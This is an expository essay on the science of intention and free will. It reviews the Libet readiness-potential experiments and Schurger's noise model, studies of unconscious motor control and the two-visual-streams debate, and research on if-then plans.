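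The philosopher David Rosenthal accepts that the decision begins before the person is aware of it, but denies that this is a problem. On his theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it, so the same state can occur first without that thought and then with it. As Bayne reports, Rosenthal argued in 2002 that the readiness potential is, or is the neural basis of, a volition that begins unconsciously and becomes conscious a third of a second later. On this view, the participant's own intention moves her hand, and she becomes aware of it slightly late. Rosenthal wrote that Libet's result seems to conflict with common sense largely because of "the view that a conscious state cannot also occur nonconsciously".

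This fits Rosenthal's wider view. In *Consciousness and its function* (2008), he argues that thoughts and desires have their effects through their content, and that being conscious adds little. If so, an intention loses nothing important by becoming conscious late. Mele also allows that people can have proximal intentions they are not conscious of. He and Rosenthal disagree about whether the readiness potential is one of them, which depends on what the build-up is. Rosenthal's theory shows how an intention could exist before the person knows of it, but it gives no separate reason to think one exists 550 milliseconds before the hand moves.

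### Noise and a threshold

In 2012 a French group proposed that the build-up might not reflect a decision at all. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, borrowed a model that researchers already used for perceptual decisions, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. Libet's participants had no evidence about when to move. Schurger and colleagues suggested that the same mechanism then runs almost entirely on noise, the random fluctuations that are always present in the brain. In each small step of time Δt, the level of activity x changes by

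δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a constant upward push, representing the mild pressure in the task to move sooner or later. The term kx is a leak that pulls x down harder the higher it gets. The last term is noise, where ξ is a fresh random number at each step, as likely to be negative as positive, and c sets the size of the noise. When x crosses a threshold, the movement follows.

Schurger and colleagues used I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, x would level off at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance, so it would never reach the threshold and the participant would never move. With noise, x fluctuates around 0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 if it is allowed to continue past the threshold. The threshold is less than one standard deviation above 0.22, so x will probably cross it before long, but the fluctuations determine exactly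 when.

The averaged curve comes from looking only at what happened before a crossing. Suppose that the threshold is 10 and that we record three runs of the process:

| | 3 seconds before | 2 seconds before | 1 second before | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 5 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Run B | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Run C | 5 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The average is flat at first and begins to climb two seconds before the crossing, much as a readiness potential does. Yet nothing special happened at that point in any of the runs. At other times the level may have risen from 3 to 6 and dropped back, but those stretches are not in the table because no crossing followed.

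Libet and colleagues considered an explanation of this general kind in 1983, but argued that something would still have to bias the random activity at the point where the averaged curve begins, and that this would be the unconscious start of the act. In Schurger's model, the bias is present throughout the trial rather than starting at that point. The curve seems to have an onset because the researcher has selected stretches of recording that end in a movement.

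To test the model, Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people, who pressed a button with the thumb. They chose the values of I, k and the threshold to match how long people waited before pressing. With the same values, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential until 150 milliseconds before the press, accounting for 96 per cent of the variation in the averaged curve.

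The researchers then added clicks at unpredictable times and told participants to press as soon as they heard one. If activity drifts up and down all the time, some clicks will come when it is near the threshold, and responses to those clicks should be faster. The recordings matched this prediction. The electrical potential was already more negative before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third, and the difference began well before the click. Participants could not have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict. They said "coincidence" whenever a click came just as they were about to press anyway, and the researchers discarded those trials.

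On this account, the brain commits to moving when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press. Participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press, on average. The decision and the person's awareness of it would then come at almost the same time, rather than a third of a second apart as Libet thought. Schurger and colleagues cautioned that their study showed only that the readiness potential could reflect fluctuations in this activity, not that it does.

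The model removes the early decision but gives consciousness no role, since it has no term for awareness. On this account, crossing the threshold is distinct from feeling an urge, which may or may not play a causal role. If the model is right, a fluctuation that the person neither chose nor noticed determines the exact moment of the movement.

Other data fit the simple accumulator model less well. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a long wait for a target with people who skipped on instruction. Brain recordings varied less and less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and the drop was larger when people chose the moment themselves, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The model could reproduce this pattern only with the added assumption that its noise shrinks before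 a self-initiated action. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, revised the noise differently, making each random input resemble the ones before it, as real neural activity does.

### Predicting choices, and choices that matter

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) describes an experiment in which people chose which button to press as well as when to move, the only choice Libet's students had. Participants lay in a brain scanner, watched a stream of letters, and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program trained on the scans could predict which button a participant would press, using activity at the front of the brain up to seven seconds before the decision.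 Because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, the actual interval may have been closer to ten seconds.

The program predicted the participant's choice correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the brain had settled the choice ten seconds ahead, and the scanner could detect this clearly, the figure should be close to 100 per cent. Scanners are imprecise, so a low figure doesn't prove that the choice was still open. But a slight early bias towards one button, which the participant then followed somewhat more often than not, would give the same result. Schurger and colleagues regard such early biases as compatible with their model and suggest that they may be random fluctuations too.

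In the earlier button-press experiments, nothing depended on which button participants pressed. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared such arbitrary choices with important ones. Participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a button to choose one. In the important trials, their choice could determine which charity received $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, both charities would receive $500 whichever one they chose. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the important ones, although the hand movement was the same.

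If that is right, the readiness potential is not a general sign of deciding, and results about it do not apply to a decision like Nora's on Monday, for which she had reasons. The experiment doesn't show that the important decisions were conscious from the start, since they might have begun unconsciously in some other way. It also differs from Libet's because people chose between options in front of them instead of picking a moment to act, so the two studies do not measure quite the same thing.

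*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined the results of 37 studies. Overall, events occurred in the order Libet had found, with the readiness potential first, then the reported intention, then the movement. But few of the studies allowed a direct comparison between the start of the readiness potential and the reported intention, so the estimate of that interval was uncertain. The first premise of Libet's argument therefore still has support, but from fewer studies than its fame would suggest.

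### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently looked for ways to find out what people are aware of without a clock, such as interrupting them and asking. In earlier experiments of this type, people said they were already preparing to move one or two seconds beforehand. This would undermine Libet's third premise, since the conscious intention might then occur as early as the readiness potential. In some of these experiments, a readiness potential preceded the interruption only when people said they had been preparing.

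Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, suspected that these results came from trials in which the interruption arrived too late to stop the movement. They asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. In roughly half the trials a tone sounded first, and the student had to hold still and say whether she had been preparing to move. In the 20 students who had a measurable readiness potential, the activity before the tone was much the same whether they answered yes or no. The recording looked like an ordinary readiness potential only when a student failed to stop in time. The researchers saw a build-up like the one in the earlier studies when they counted these failures as "yes" answers.

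So people do not seem to experience the early part of the readiness potential as preparing to move. Rosenthal could accept this, because an intention the person is not yet conscious of wouldn't show up in her answers. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped to defend conscious initiation by placing the conscious intention a second or two earlier. Gavenas and colleagues add that the question may disturb what it is meant to measure, since it takes time to answer and may change how the movement develops.

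They also simulated several explanations, including a rival to Schurger's model in which activity rises to the threshold in a straight line, steeply in some trials and gently in others. This rival also reproduces the readiness potential and the waiting times. Only one of the four combinations in their main analysis matched the students' answers. It combined random fluctuations with the assumption that people judge whether they were preparing by how the activity develops just after the tone. But if the answers are unrelated to the readiness potential, every model fits. The evidence was mixed on whether the answers varied with a different signal, a weakening of certain rhythms over the part of the brain that controls the hand. A standard test found a difference in this signal between "yes" and "no" trials, but a Bayesian comparison slightly favoured no difference.

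Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) tested whether bodily sensations influence performance in Libet's task and reported, in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, that moderate changes to those sensations had no effect. Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to measure. *Action fluency and conscious intention* lists four features that can make an action voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing external immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most experiments examine only one of these. Libet's task allowed people to move spontaneously but gave them no reason to move at one moment rather than another.

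As of 2026, the order of events that Libet reported still stands, but his second premise is in serious doubt. Many researchers no longer take the onset of the readiness potential to be the moment of decision, and Schurger's model explains how the readiness potential could arise without a decision. It is still unclear whether that model is correct and when people become aware of intending to move.

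### The plan to flex

Even if all four of Libet's premises were true, they would concern only the proximal intention to flex now. When the spot began to circle, each student already had another intention, because she had agreed to flex her hand during the session, to let the spot go round once first, and to report what she noticed. *The performance of mind* raises this objection and argues that the conscious intention to move the finger was in place before the readiness potential began, and that people become aware late only of the exact timing. It also describes the build-up as a consciously guided process. This is a further claim, because a student may have agreed to the plan consciously and then waited without thinking about it.

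In Bratman's terms, the participant had a partial plan that left only the exact moment open. Nora's plan leaves the exact moment open too, since it makes no difference to her plan whether she stands up ten or eleven seconds after 1:30. Libet's task is unusual in that the participants had nothing else left to settle, and he had asked them not to settle the moment in advance.

The earlier plan appears in Schurger's equation as the constant push I, which represents the demand to move at some point in the trial. A participant takes on this demand by agreeing to the task. If we set I to zero and keep the other values, activity fluctuates around zero, and the threshold is about three standard deviations away instead of less than one. Activity then rarely crosses the threshold, and the hand mostly stays still. Noise determines when the hand moves, but only because the participant has already agreed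 to move.

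## Movements controlled without awareness, 1991–2026

The students in Libet's study flexed a wrist without aiming at anything. Most movements have a target, so something has to steer them after they begin. When Nora drove across town, she kept correcting the wheel in ways she could not have described afterwards. Since 1991, several experiments have measured how much people notice such corrections.

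### Corrections that people notice late, or not at all

In *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, Castiello (1991) asked people to grasp an object that sometimes moved just as the hand set off. They had to follow it to its new position and call out "Tah!" as soon as they noticed the change. When the object moved, the hand's acceleration peaked at 107 milliseconds instead of the usual 120, so the correction had begun by then. The call came 420 milliseconds after the object moved, more than 300 milliseconds after the correction began. Doing both tasks together did not delay either response, since the timing of each was the same when people only had to reach or only had to call.

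Some of this delay comes from producing the call, so awareness must lag behind the hand by less than the full interval. But if awareness had come first, people would have had to notice the move within about a tenth of a second and then take another three-tenths to say "Tah!". Haggard and Magno's participants took only 231 milliseconds to respond to a sound by activating a hand muscle. The comparison is rough because speaking is a different response, but it suggests that the hand started first.

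In other cases people never notice. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) had people draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, and people moved their hand the opposite way until the line looked straight. With a 10-degree tilt, the hand would end up about 3.5 centimetres to one side after a 20-centimetre line. Yet when people said afterwards where their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated the deviation, and nine of the thirteen even got its direction wrong. They did no better when they answered by drawing the path with their eyes closed.

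A third experiment set the hand against an instruction. In *An 'automatic pilot' for the hand*, Pisella (2000) and seven co-authors asked people to point quickly at a green target. On one trial in five, the target jumped sideways as the finger set off. One group had to follow it, while the other had to stop moving. In the second group, the finger went to the new position on 9 per cent of the trials with a jump. What people did depended on how long the movement took:

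| Duration of the movement | Told to follow the target | Told to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 ms | Too fast to correct | Too fast to correct |
| 200–240 ms | Some corrections | Corrections just as often |
| 240–300 ms | More corrections | Fewer corrections, as stopping begins to work |
| Over 300 ms | Corrections continue | No more forbidden corrections |

Carelessness would have produced mistakes at every speed, not only in this narrow range. The people who made them were frustrated and knew at once that they had gone wrong. When Pisella's team signalled the change by swapping the colours of a red and a green target, nobody in the stopping group went to the new green one. The automatic correction seems to respond to a change of place but not of colour.

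In this experiment, people made a movement that went against what they intended at the time. The target's jump was easy to see, so unlike the other two experiments, this one is not mainly about what people fail to notice.

### Patient DF and two kinds of vision

In 1988 carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed a 34-year-old woman whom researchers call DF. Afterwards she could still see colours and textures, but she could no longer recognise objects, or her husband, by sight. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, describes tests in which he and his colleagues cut a large slot in an upright disc and set it at different angles. The angles DF reported bore little or no relation to the real ones. But she had no difficulty posting a card through the slot, and her hand began turning the right way as soon as she started to reach.

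DF showed the same split with size. When healthy people reach for a block, they open their finger and thumb in advance, and they open them wider for a wider block. DF did this too, even with blocks she could not tell apart. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without reaching for it, her answers were unrelated to its actual width.

Milner and Melvyn Goodale explained this by dividing the brain's visual areas into two streams. The ventral stream runs from the primary visual cortex to the lower part of the temporal lobe and serves recognition, memory and conscious perception. The dorsal stream runs from the primary visual cortex to the back of the parietal lobe and guides movements as they happen. On both sides of the brain, DF had lost an area of the ventral stream that processes shape, but an area of the dorsal stream for grasping still became active when she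 grasped things.

Complementary evidence comes from patients with parietal damage. One of them, R.V., could easily tell irregular flat objects apart but placed her fingers so badly that the objects often slipped from her grasp, whereas DF picked them up securely but could not tell them apart. I.G., whose stroke had damaged both parietal lobes, took part in the stopping experiment. She never made the forbidden corrections, though she could stop as quickly as anyone else. When her task was to follow the target, she mostly did so slowly, explaining that she first had to work out which way it had jumped.

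DF's abilities have limits that fit the theory. She could not shape her hand to the width of a block she had seen two seconds after it was taken away, whereas healthy people can do this after thirty seconds. When she tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and her errors were usually 90 degrees, as if she could use only one edge at a time. According to *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, she also had trouble choosing where best to hold an object in order to use it.

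### How well the evidence has lasted

Later tests complicated DF's case. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, accept that she also has dorsal-stream damage, which has grown since her first scans. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* also reports thinned cortex in part of this stream on both sides of the brain. Marc Himmelbach's group compared her early results with those of 20 new controls of her age and found that she was slightly worse at posting cards. Whitwell and colleagues found a modest deficit in how she adjusts her grip. But across two decades of tests, her grip followed the width of the blocks, while her estimates of their width stayed at chance.

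Thomas Schenk raised a different doubt by using a mirror to show DF a block where there was nothing to touch. Her hand no longer adjusted to its width. He concluded that she normally uses what she feels when her fingers close on an object to correct her next attempt. Whitwell and colleagues answer that people who reach for something they cannot touch are only pretending to grasp it, and that pretending depends on how big the object looks, which DF cannot tell. They point out that healthy people's grip in this task resembles their estimates of size more than their normal grasping.

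Even if DF's case were clear, it would show only what one person with brain damage can do. Visual illusions seemed to show the same division in people without brain damage. In one illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks bigger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. In *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995) tested this illusion on 14 people, using thin discs like poker chips. The illusion strongly affected their judgments of size, but when they reached for a disc, the opening between finger and thumb depended largely on its true size.

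Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, argue that this compared unlike things. People judged the two discs against each other but grasped only one, and judging them against each other makes the illusion about 50 per cent stronger than judging each against a neutral disc. The measures also differ in scale. In one earlier study, making a disc 1 millimetre wider made people's finger-and-thumb estimates 1.6 millimetres wider, whereas grip typically widens by only about 0.82 millimetres. An illusion that added 1.6 millimetres to the estimate and 0.8 to the grip would therefore have about the same effect on both, equivalent to widening the disc by about 1 millimetre, even though the first figure is twice the second.

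Kopiske and colleagues tested 144 people in four laboratories, after reviewers had approved their methods and predictions. When they showed one disc at a time and made this correction, the illusion affected grip about as much as it affected perception. They also tested Goodale's earlier suggestion that people moved their fingers as if the surrounding circles were obstacles, and the results went against it.

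Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, went back to showing two discs and tracked the eyes of 24 people. Their grip again resisted the illusion, while their estimates of size did not, and differences in where they looked could not explain this. Bruno and Uccelli (2024), in *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing*, used an illusion in which a large ball makes the next one seem smaller. The illusion could change people's grip, have no effect on it or affect it in the opposite direction, depending on whether they saw or felt the first ball and where it was.

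Kopiske and colleagues ran by far the largest of these studies, and they could not adjust their predictions to suit the results. Critics can still object that testing with a single disc differs from the original test. Either way, the illusions are no longer secure evidence that healthy people see with one system and grasp with another. Another supposed sign of separate systems is that grasping does not follow Weber's law, which states that the smallest difference people can detect grows with the object's size. *Modal and amodal cognition* reports that this claim, too, may rest on faulty analyses.

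The theory has also become less strict. Milner describes many connections between the streams and thinks that complex or delayed movements need both. Critical papers such as *A fresh look at the two visual streams* argue that evidence of this kind undermines the theory's central claims. Pisella and Yves Rossetti, who worked together on the stopping experiment, later reviewed the theory with Robert McIntosh in *Rise and fall of the two visual systems theory* (2017). But the experiments on moving targets and tilted lines measured the gap between correction and awareness directly, so their results would stand even if there were only one visual system.

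### From two streams to unconscious control

Several philosophers have used these findings to argue that conscious vision does less than it seems to. Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, sets out their claims before replying to them. The best known is by Andy Clark (not the Clark who wrote about Anna and her affair). It goes roughly as follows:

1. People's conscious experience of what they see depends mainly on the ventral stream.
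2. The dorsal stream uses visual information to program and steer their movements.
3. So conscious visual experience does not steer their movements.
4. Its job is to select what to act on and what to do with it.

When Nora sees her car keys among the papers on her desk, conscious vision lets her pick them out and decide to take them. On Clark's view, other processes then move her hand to the keys and shape her fingers to grasp them. He says the dorsal stream programs "even the gross heading and kinematics" of a reach, meaning its general direction and how it unfolds, and not only the last few millimetres.

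Wayne Wu's claim is stronger than Clark's in one way. Clark denies that conscious vision steers actions, whereas Wu says that some of the visual representations that directly guide ordinary actions are unconscious. These might include the ones that guide Nora's hand to her keys, not just those of a brain-damaged patient or a person rushing in a laboratory. But Wu says only "some", so conscious vision could still guide other actions, or other parts of the same action.

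Briscoe resists the argument from illusions in *Another Look at the Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*. He holds that conscious vision and visually guided action both locate things in relation to the person's own body. If so, conscious vision at least provides information in a form that could guide a hand. Critics of the two-stream theory challenge the first two premises more directly. If shape processing in the ventral stream regularly contributes to reaching, the third step no longer follows.

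### Shepherd's reply

Shepherd starts with a standard model of how the nervous system controls a movement. Applied to Nora's keys, it works like this:

1. The system receives a goal, such as having her hand on the keys.
2. One component, the inverse model, works out a command to the muscles that should achieve the goal.
3. Another, the forward model, receives a copy of the command and predicts what she will see and feel if the muscles carry it out.
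4. Further components compare the goal with the prediction, the goal with what actually happens, and the prediction with what actually happens. Any mismatch leads to a new command or improves later predictions.

Even a simple reach needs many such loops at once, for the arm, the wrist and the grip, and nobody supposes that people are conscious of all of them. Shepherd therefore defines a person's control of an action as conscious if conscious states or processes make critical causal contributions to that control. Consciousness does not have to be in charge, and unconscious processes can carry out much of the control.

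"Critical" here refers to how much a conscious state contributes to control. Shepherd holds that people have more control the more closely their behaviour matches the content of the state that guides it, usually an intention, as long as the match is not a fluke. To find out whether a conscious state matters, we compare similar situations with and without it. Suppose a golfer intends to hole a hundred putts. If she holes 90 when she consciously watches the ball and 60 when she does not, and everything else is the same, her conscious watching makes a large contribution. Shepherd admits that we can seldom measure this in practice, because it is hard to remove a conscious state without changing anything else.

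Shepherd then distinguishes two aspects of control. The executive aspect includes making, filling in, monitoring and revising a plan. The implementational aspect turns a fairly definite goal into movement. For example, Peter Pan, fighting Captain Hook, plans to lure him into exposing his left side. Peter implements this plan by lunging, ducking and adjusting his grip. If he is wounded and decides to escape instead, that decision is part of executive control. Shepherd does not think the line between the two aspects is sharp, but some people with brain damage have trouble mainly with one of them. Some find it hard to perform basic movements, while others move well but no longer understand how tools relate to actions.

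The distinction lets him answer Clark, who assigns selection to conscious vision and steering to other processes, as if selection ended when the movement starts. Peter has to keep choosing throughout the fight, so if conscious vision helps him choose, it also helps control the fight as it happens.

Shepherd adds that some of Clark's evidence is consistent with what people believe about themselves. Few people think they consciously set the gap between finger and thumb to the nearest millimetre. People would be surprised only if consciousness made no difference where it clearly seems to, as when someone pays close attention while moving her arm slowly along a planned path.

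He also offers evidence that conscious vision contributes during a movement. In one experiment, people hit a ball towards the point of an arrow-like figure that makes a line look longer or shorter than it is. In some trials, the experimenters flipped the figure's tails after the hitting movement had begun. The speed at which the bat struck the ball changed in line with the apparent change in length. Information from conscious perception, or at least information subject to the same illusion, had apparently influenced the movement after it started.

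In the second experiment, experienced golfers took five-foot putts until they missed one, after an average of 23 putts. The researchers measured how long each golfer's gaze rested on its target. Before the stroke, this did not differ between successful putts and the miss. During the stroke, it was over 800 milliseconds on successful putts but 560 on the miss, and just afterwards it was 400 on successful putts but under 100 on the miss. Shepherd interprets the shorter gaze as a failure of visual attention, and suggests that consciously focusing on the ball may be critical to a good putt.

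Neither experiment separates the effects of consciousness from those of the processes that accompany it. The equipment recorded where the golfers looked, not what they experienced, and a golfer might look away because she senses that the putt is going wrong. The processing that makes a line look longer might influence the hand even if the experience itself has no effect. Shepherd partly concedes this, saying only that conscious processes could control attention in putting. His evidence is stronger as an objection to Clark's argument than as support for the claim that conscious experience steers movements.

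### Skill and speed

Experts may rely less on consciousness to guide their actions than other people do. The basketball player Larry Bird said that he often passed the ball without realising it until a moment later. Studies also suggest that skilled performers do worse if they attend to the details of their movements. Hubert Dreyfus describes a chess grandmaster who, with only seconds for each move, responds to patterns on the board without comparing alternatives. The grandmaster has stopped deliberating, but he is still conscious of what he is doing, because he experiences a strong sense of what the position requires.

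Shepherd argues that deliberate conscious effort can help experts too. In one study, elite high-jumpers cleared the bar more often after imagining the jump while moving than after imagining it while standing still. Because the imagining came before the jump, the study shows how conscious preparation can help a skilled action, but not whether consciousness guides the action.

Cricket is a harder case, because a top-level ball reaches the batter about half a second after release. David Papineau argues that this leaves no time for a conscious decision. Batters insist that they watch the ball onto the bat, but most researchers believed that the eyes could not keep up with it. A later study of two leading Australian batters found that they looked ahead to where the ball would meet the bat and waited for it there. Their reports were therefore more accurate than researchers had assumed, though the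 study did not test whether seeing the ball helped. Shepherd thinks the question is still open for actions this fast.

Even if Papineau is right about decisions in that half-second, it doesn't follow that batting is unplanned. A batter may have decided to play defensively before the bowler releases the ball, and that decision determines much of what she does when it arrives.

### What the plan leaves open

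As in Libet's experiment, people had nearly always decided what to do when they agreed to the task. DF intended to put the card through the slot, and could have said so. People at the tablet intended to make the line on the screen look straight, and they succeeded. Neither intention specified the angle of the wrist or the path of the hidden hand. Processes the person could not observe handled those details, which fits Bratman's view that whatever guides detailed movements need not be an intention. How a plan activates these processes is a separate problem.

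Those processes still depend on what the person is trying to do. Wu himself argues that intentions influence vision. Shepherd cites an experiment that showed each eye a different sphere, so people's awareness switched between the two. When people controlled the movement of one sphere by hand, they saw it for longer at a time. An unconscious process may guide Nora's hand to her keys, but it does so because she means to take them.

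Unconscious processes do not fill in everything a plan leaves open. If Nora finds the road to the dentist closed, she has to choose another, and on Shepherd's account this choice is part of controlling her drive. To make it, she must at least be able to use her plan in her reasoning. She does not need this ability to make the small movements that take her round the next corner.

DF's two-second limit also suggests that this kind of steering cannot serve as a distal intention, because it seems to depend on having the object in front of her. She could still plan for absent objects because she remembered their sizes. When she pretended to pick up an imaginary orange, her hand opened wider than for an imaginary strawberry. Nora's plan on Monday similarly relies on what she remembers about the surgery and the roads, not on anything she can see.

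The stopping experiment comes closest to challenging the control that plans have over action. People intended to touch the target but to stop if it jumped, and sometimes their hands kept moving to touch it after it had jumped. A plan can evidently fail to control action even when the person remembers it and knows that its condition has been met. But this happened on only 9 per cent of the trials with a jump, and almost only in movements that lasted less than 300 milliseconds.

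## Automatic action, with and without a prior plan, 1993–2026

In the stopping experiment, people's hands sometimes kept moving when they meant to stop. At half past one on Friday, Nora has the opposite problem. She has a plan to leave now but is still at her desk answering an email. She may look at the clock, remember the dentist and decide to get up. Or seeing the clock may make her get up without any further decision, because of what she decided on Monday.

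Psychologists have studied this kind of automatic start in two ways. Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues asked people to make a conscious plan and checked whether they later carried it out automatically. John Bargh and others tested whether cues could lead people to pursue a goal they had never planned to pursue. The findings about plans have held up much better than those about unplanned goals.

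### If-then plans

In 1993 Gollwitzer, a German psychologist, distinguished goal intentions from implementation intentions. A goal intention is a commitment to a result, such as Nora's intention to have her tooth treated. An implementation intention has the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", for example "if it is half past one, I will get my coat". It serves the goal by settling when, where and how to act. In Bratman's terms, it helps fill in a partial plan.

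Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, describe two processes meant to make such plans work. Choosing a cue keeps the person's mental representation of it active, so she notices the cue more readily when it comes. Planning a response to the cue links the two, so the response starts quickly, with little effort and without a second decision. People normally acquire such links through long practice, but Gollwitzer claims that a single conscious act of planning can produce one.

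People often fail to do what they intend. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report that when experimenters changed people's intentions by a medium to large amount, behaviour changed by only a small to medium amount. Forgetting is one reason. In a laboratory study they cite, 8 per cent of healthy young adults forgot to carry out an intention after five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when they had to divide their attention.

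In 1997, Sheina Orbell and colleagues tested if-then planning outside the laboratory, in a study of breast self-examination. Of the women who had made a plan, 64 per cent examined themselves, compared with 14 per cent of the control group. Of the women in the control group who did not examine themselves, 70 per cent said they had forgotten.

*Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, by Gollwitzer and Oettingen, describes another study with a more careful control. Hospital patients withdrawing from opiates had until the end of the day to write a short CV. Half planned when and where they would start writing, and the rest planned when and where they would eat lunch. Of those who planned the writing, 80 per cent produced a CV, while none of the others did. The two groups said they were equally committed to the task, so the plan does not seem to have worked by making people more committed.

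In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average planner did better than about 74 per cent of people who had only the goal. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests is now the better guide. Its estimates range from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or behaviour. At the bottom of that range, the average planner does better than about 61 per cent of people with only the goal. Plans had larger effects when they took the if-then form, when people cared about the goal, and when people rehearsed the plan.

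### How people keep a plan in memory

Nora seldom thinks about her plan between Monday and Friday, but it may still affect what she notices. Goschke and Kuhl reported in 1993 that people recognise material faster if they intend to act on it. Henk Aarts and colleagues found something similar in 1999 with students who had to redeem a coupon on their way through a cafeteria. All the students knew where to redeem it, but only half had turned this information into an if-then plan. Before they set off, they judged whether strings of letters were words. The planners were quicker to recognise words connected with the place, and more of them redeemed the coupon. The quicker recognition statistically accounted for the link between planning and redeeming.

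A plan can also come to mind without the person searching for it. Gollwitzer's group played a different recording into each ear and told people to attend to one. When the ignored ear heard words connected with a planned situation, performance suffered more in people who had made an if-then plan than in those who had only a goal. The words apparently drew their attention even though they were trying to listen to something else. In another study, people who had planned when and where to do a task took a surprise memory test. They recalled the situations they had chosen better than those they had not, both immediately and two days later.

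It is less clear what happens to the link between cue and response once the plan is over. In a 1994 study, if-then plans stopped having any effect once the experimenter told people they no longer needed to reach the goal. Yet in some other memory experiments, people who had finished a task still performed the planned action when the cue came up again. If Nora reaches for her coat at half past one the following Friday, with no appointment to go to, she isn't settled on going anywhere, so in Bratman's sense she no longer has the intention. The link therefore cannot simply be the intention, even if the intention created it.

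### Cues too brief to see

If a cue triggers the response by itself, it might do so even when the person doesn't consciously see it. Bayer, Achtziger and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Responding to Subliminal Cues* (2009).

In one experiment, a woman insulted students over an intercom, accusing them of not cooperating. Her colleague urged them all to complain, and told some of them to commit to an if-then plan to complain as soon as they saw the woman. The students then read words aloud as fast as they could. Before each word, a face appeared for about a hundredth of a second, too briefly for them to see. Students with the if-then plan read words useful for complaining, such as "rude", in 513 milliseconds after the insulting woman's face and in 528 after another face. Students who had only the goal of complaining showed no such pattern. But the students with the plan also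 read friendly words 31 milliseconds more slowly after the woman's face, about twice the time they gained on the complaining words.

The other experiment measured an action. Students pressed one key for angular figures and another for rounded ones. One group silently repeated three times, "If I see a triangle, then I will press the right key particularly fast!" The other group drew the triangle three times, so that they were familiar with it too. (For some students a circle took the triangle's place.) In each of 360 trials, a figure flashed up for about 11 milliseconds, a pattern covered it, and about a second later a clearly visible figure appeared for them to classify. The planners' average times, in milliseconds, were:

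| Figure to classify | After an unseen triangle | After an unseen neutral figure |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 416 | 426 |
| Another angular figure | 434 | 443 |
| A rounded figure | 456 | 455 |

The unseen triangle made the planned key press about 10 milliseconds faster, even when the visible figure was a different angular shape. This suggests the triangle prepared the response and did not merely help people see triangles. It had no significant effect on students who had drawn the triangle.

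The evidence is weaker than Bayer and colleagues suggest. Their conclusion depends on the two groups showing different patterns, and they report this difference as significant at the 5 per cent level. But the statistic they give (F = 3.04, with 2 and 80 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a probability of about 5.3 per cent. More importantly, the students saw a figure on every trial and knew they had to classify it, so the unseen triangle only sped up a key press they were about to make consciously.

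Practice alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups, if the difference is real. Kunde, Kiesel and Hoffmann (2003) describe a hypothesis that people first learn to respond to things they see, and that the same things can later prompt the response even when unseen. All of Bayer's students, including those who only drew the triangle, had seen many triangles and pressed the same key for each one. Yet the unseen triangle did not speed up the students who only drew it.

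An older laboratory finding comes closer to showing an unseen cue starting an action. Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, describes experiments in which people had to press a button as soon as they saw a signal. A black disc appeared very briefly and was then masked by a black ring. People said afterwards that they had seen only the ring. Yet they pressed about 160 to 165 milliseconds after the disc, however long the ring took to follow, and about as fast as when there was only one signal. They seem to have responded to the disc. If so, they acted on an intention they had formed when they agreed to the instructions at the start of the experiment, not one they formed after seeing the disc.

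### What if-then plans cost

A plan that helps someone notice one opportunity can make her miss others. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer report an experiment in which people listened to a story and had to type the first letter of every five-letter word. Some made if-then plans for "Laura" and "mouse", which accounted for half the opportunities. They caught those two words more often than people without plans, but missed more of the other five-letter words. In a companion experiment, where the relevant words were easy to spot and only the response was difficult, planning improved performance on the chosen words without worsening it on the others. Missing the other words therefore seems to result from how people search for opportunities, not from the automatic response.

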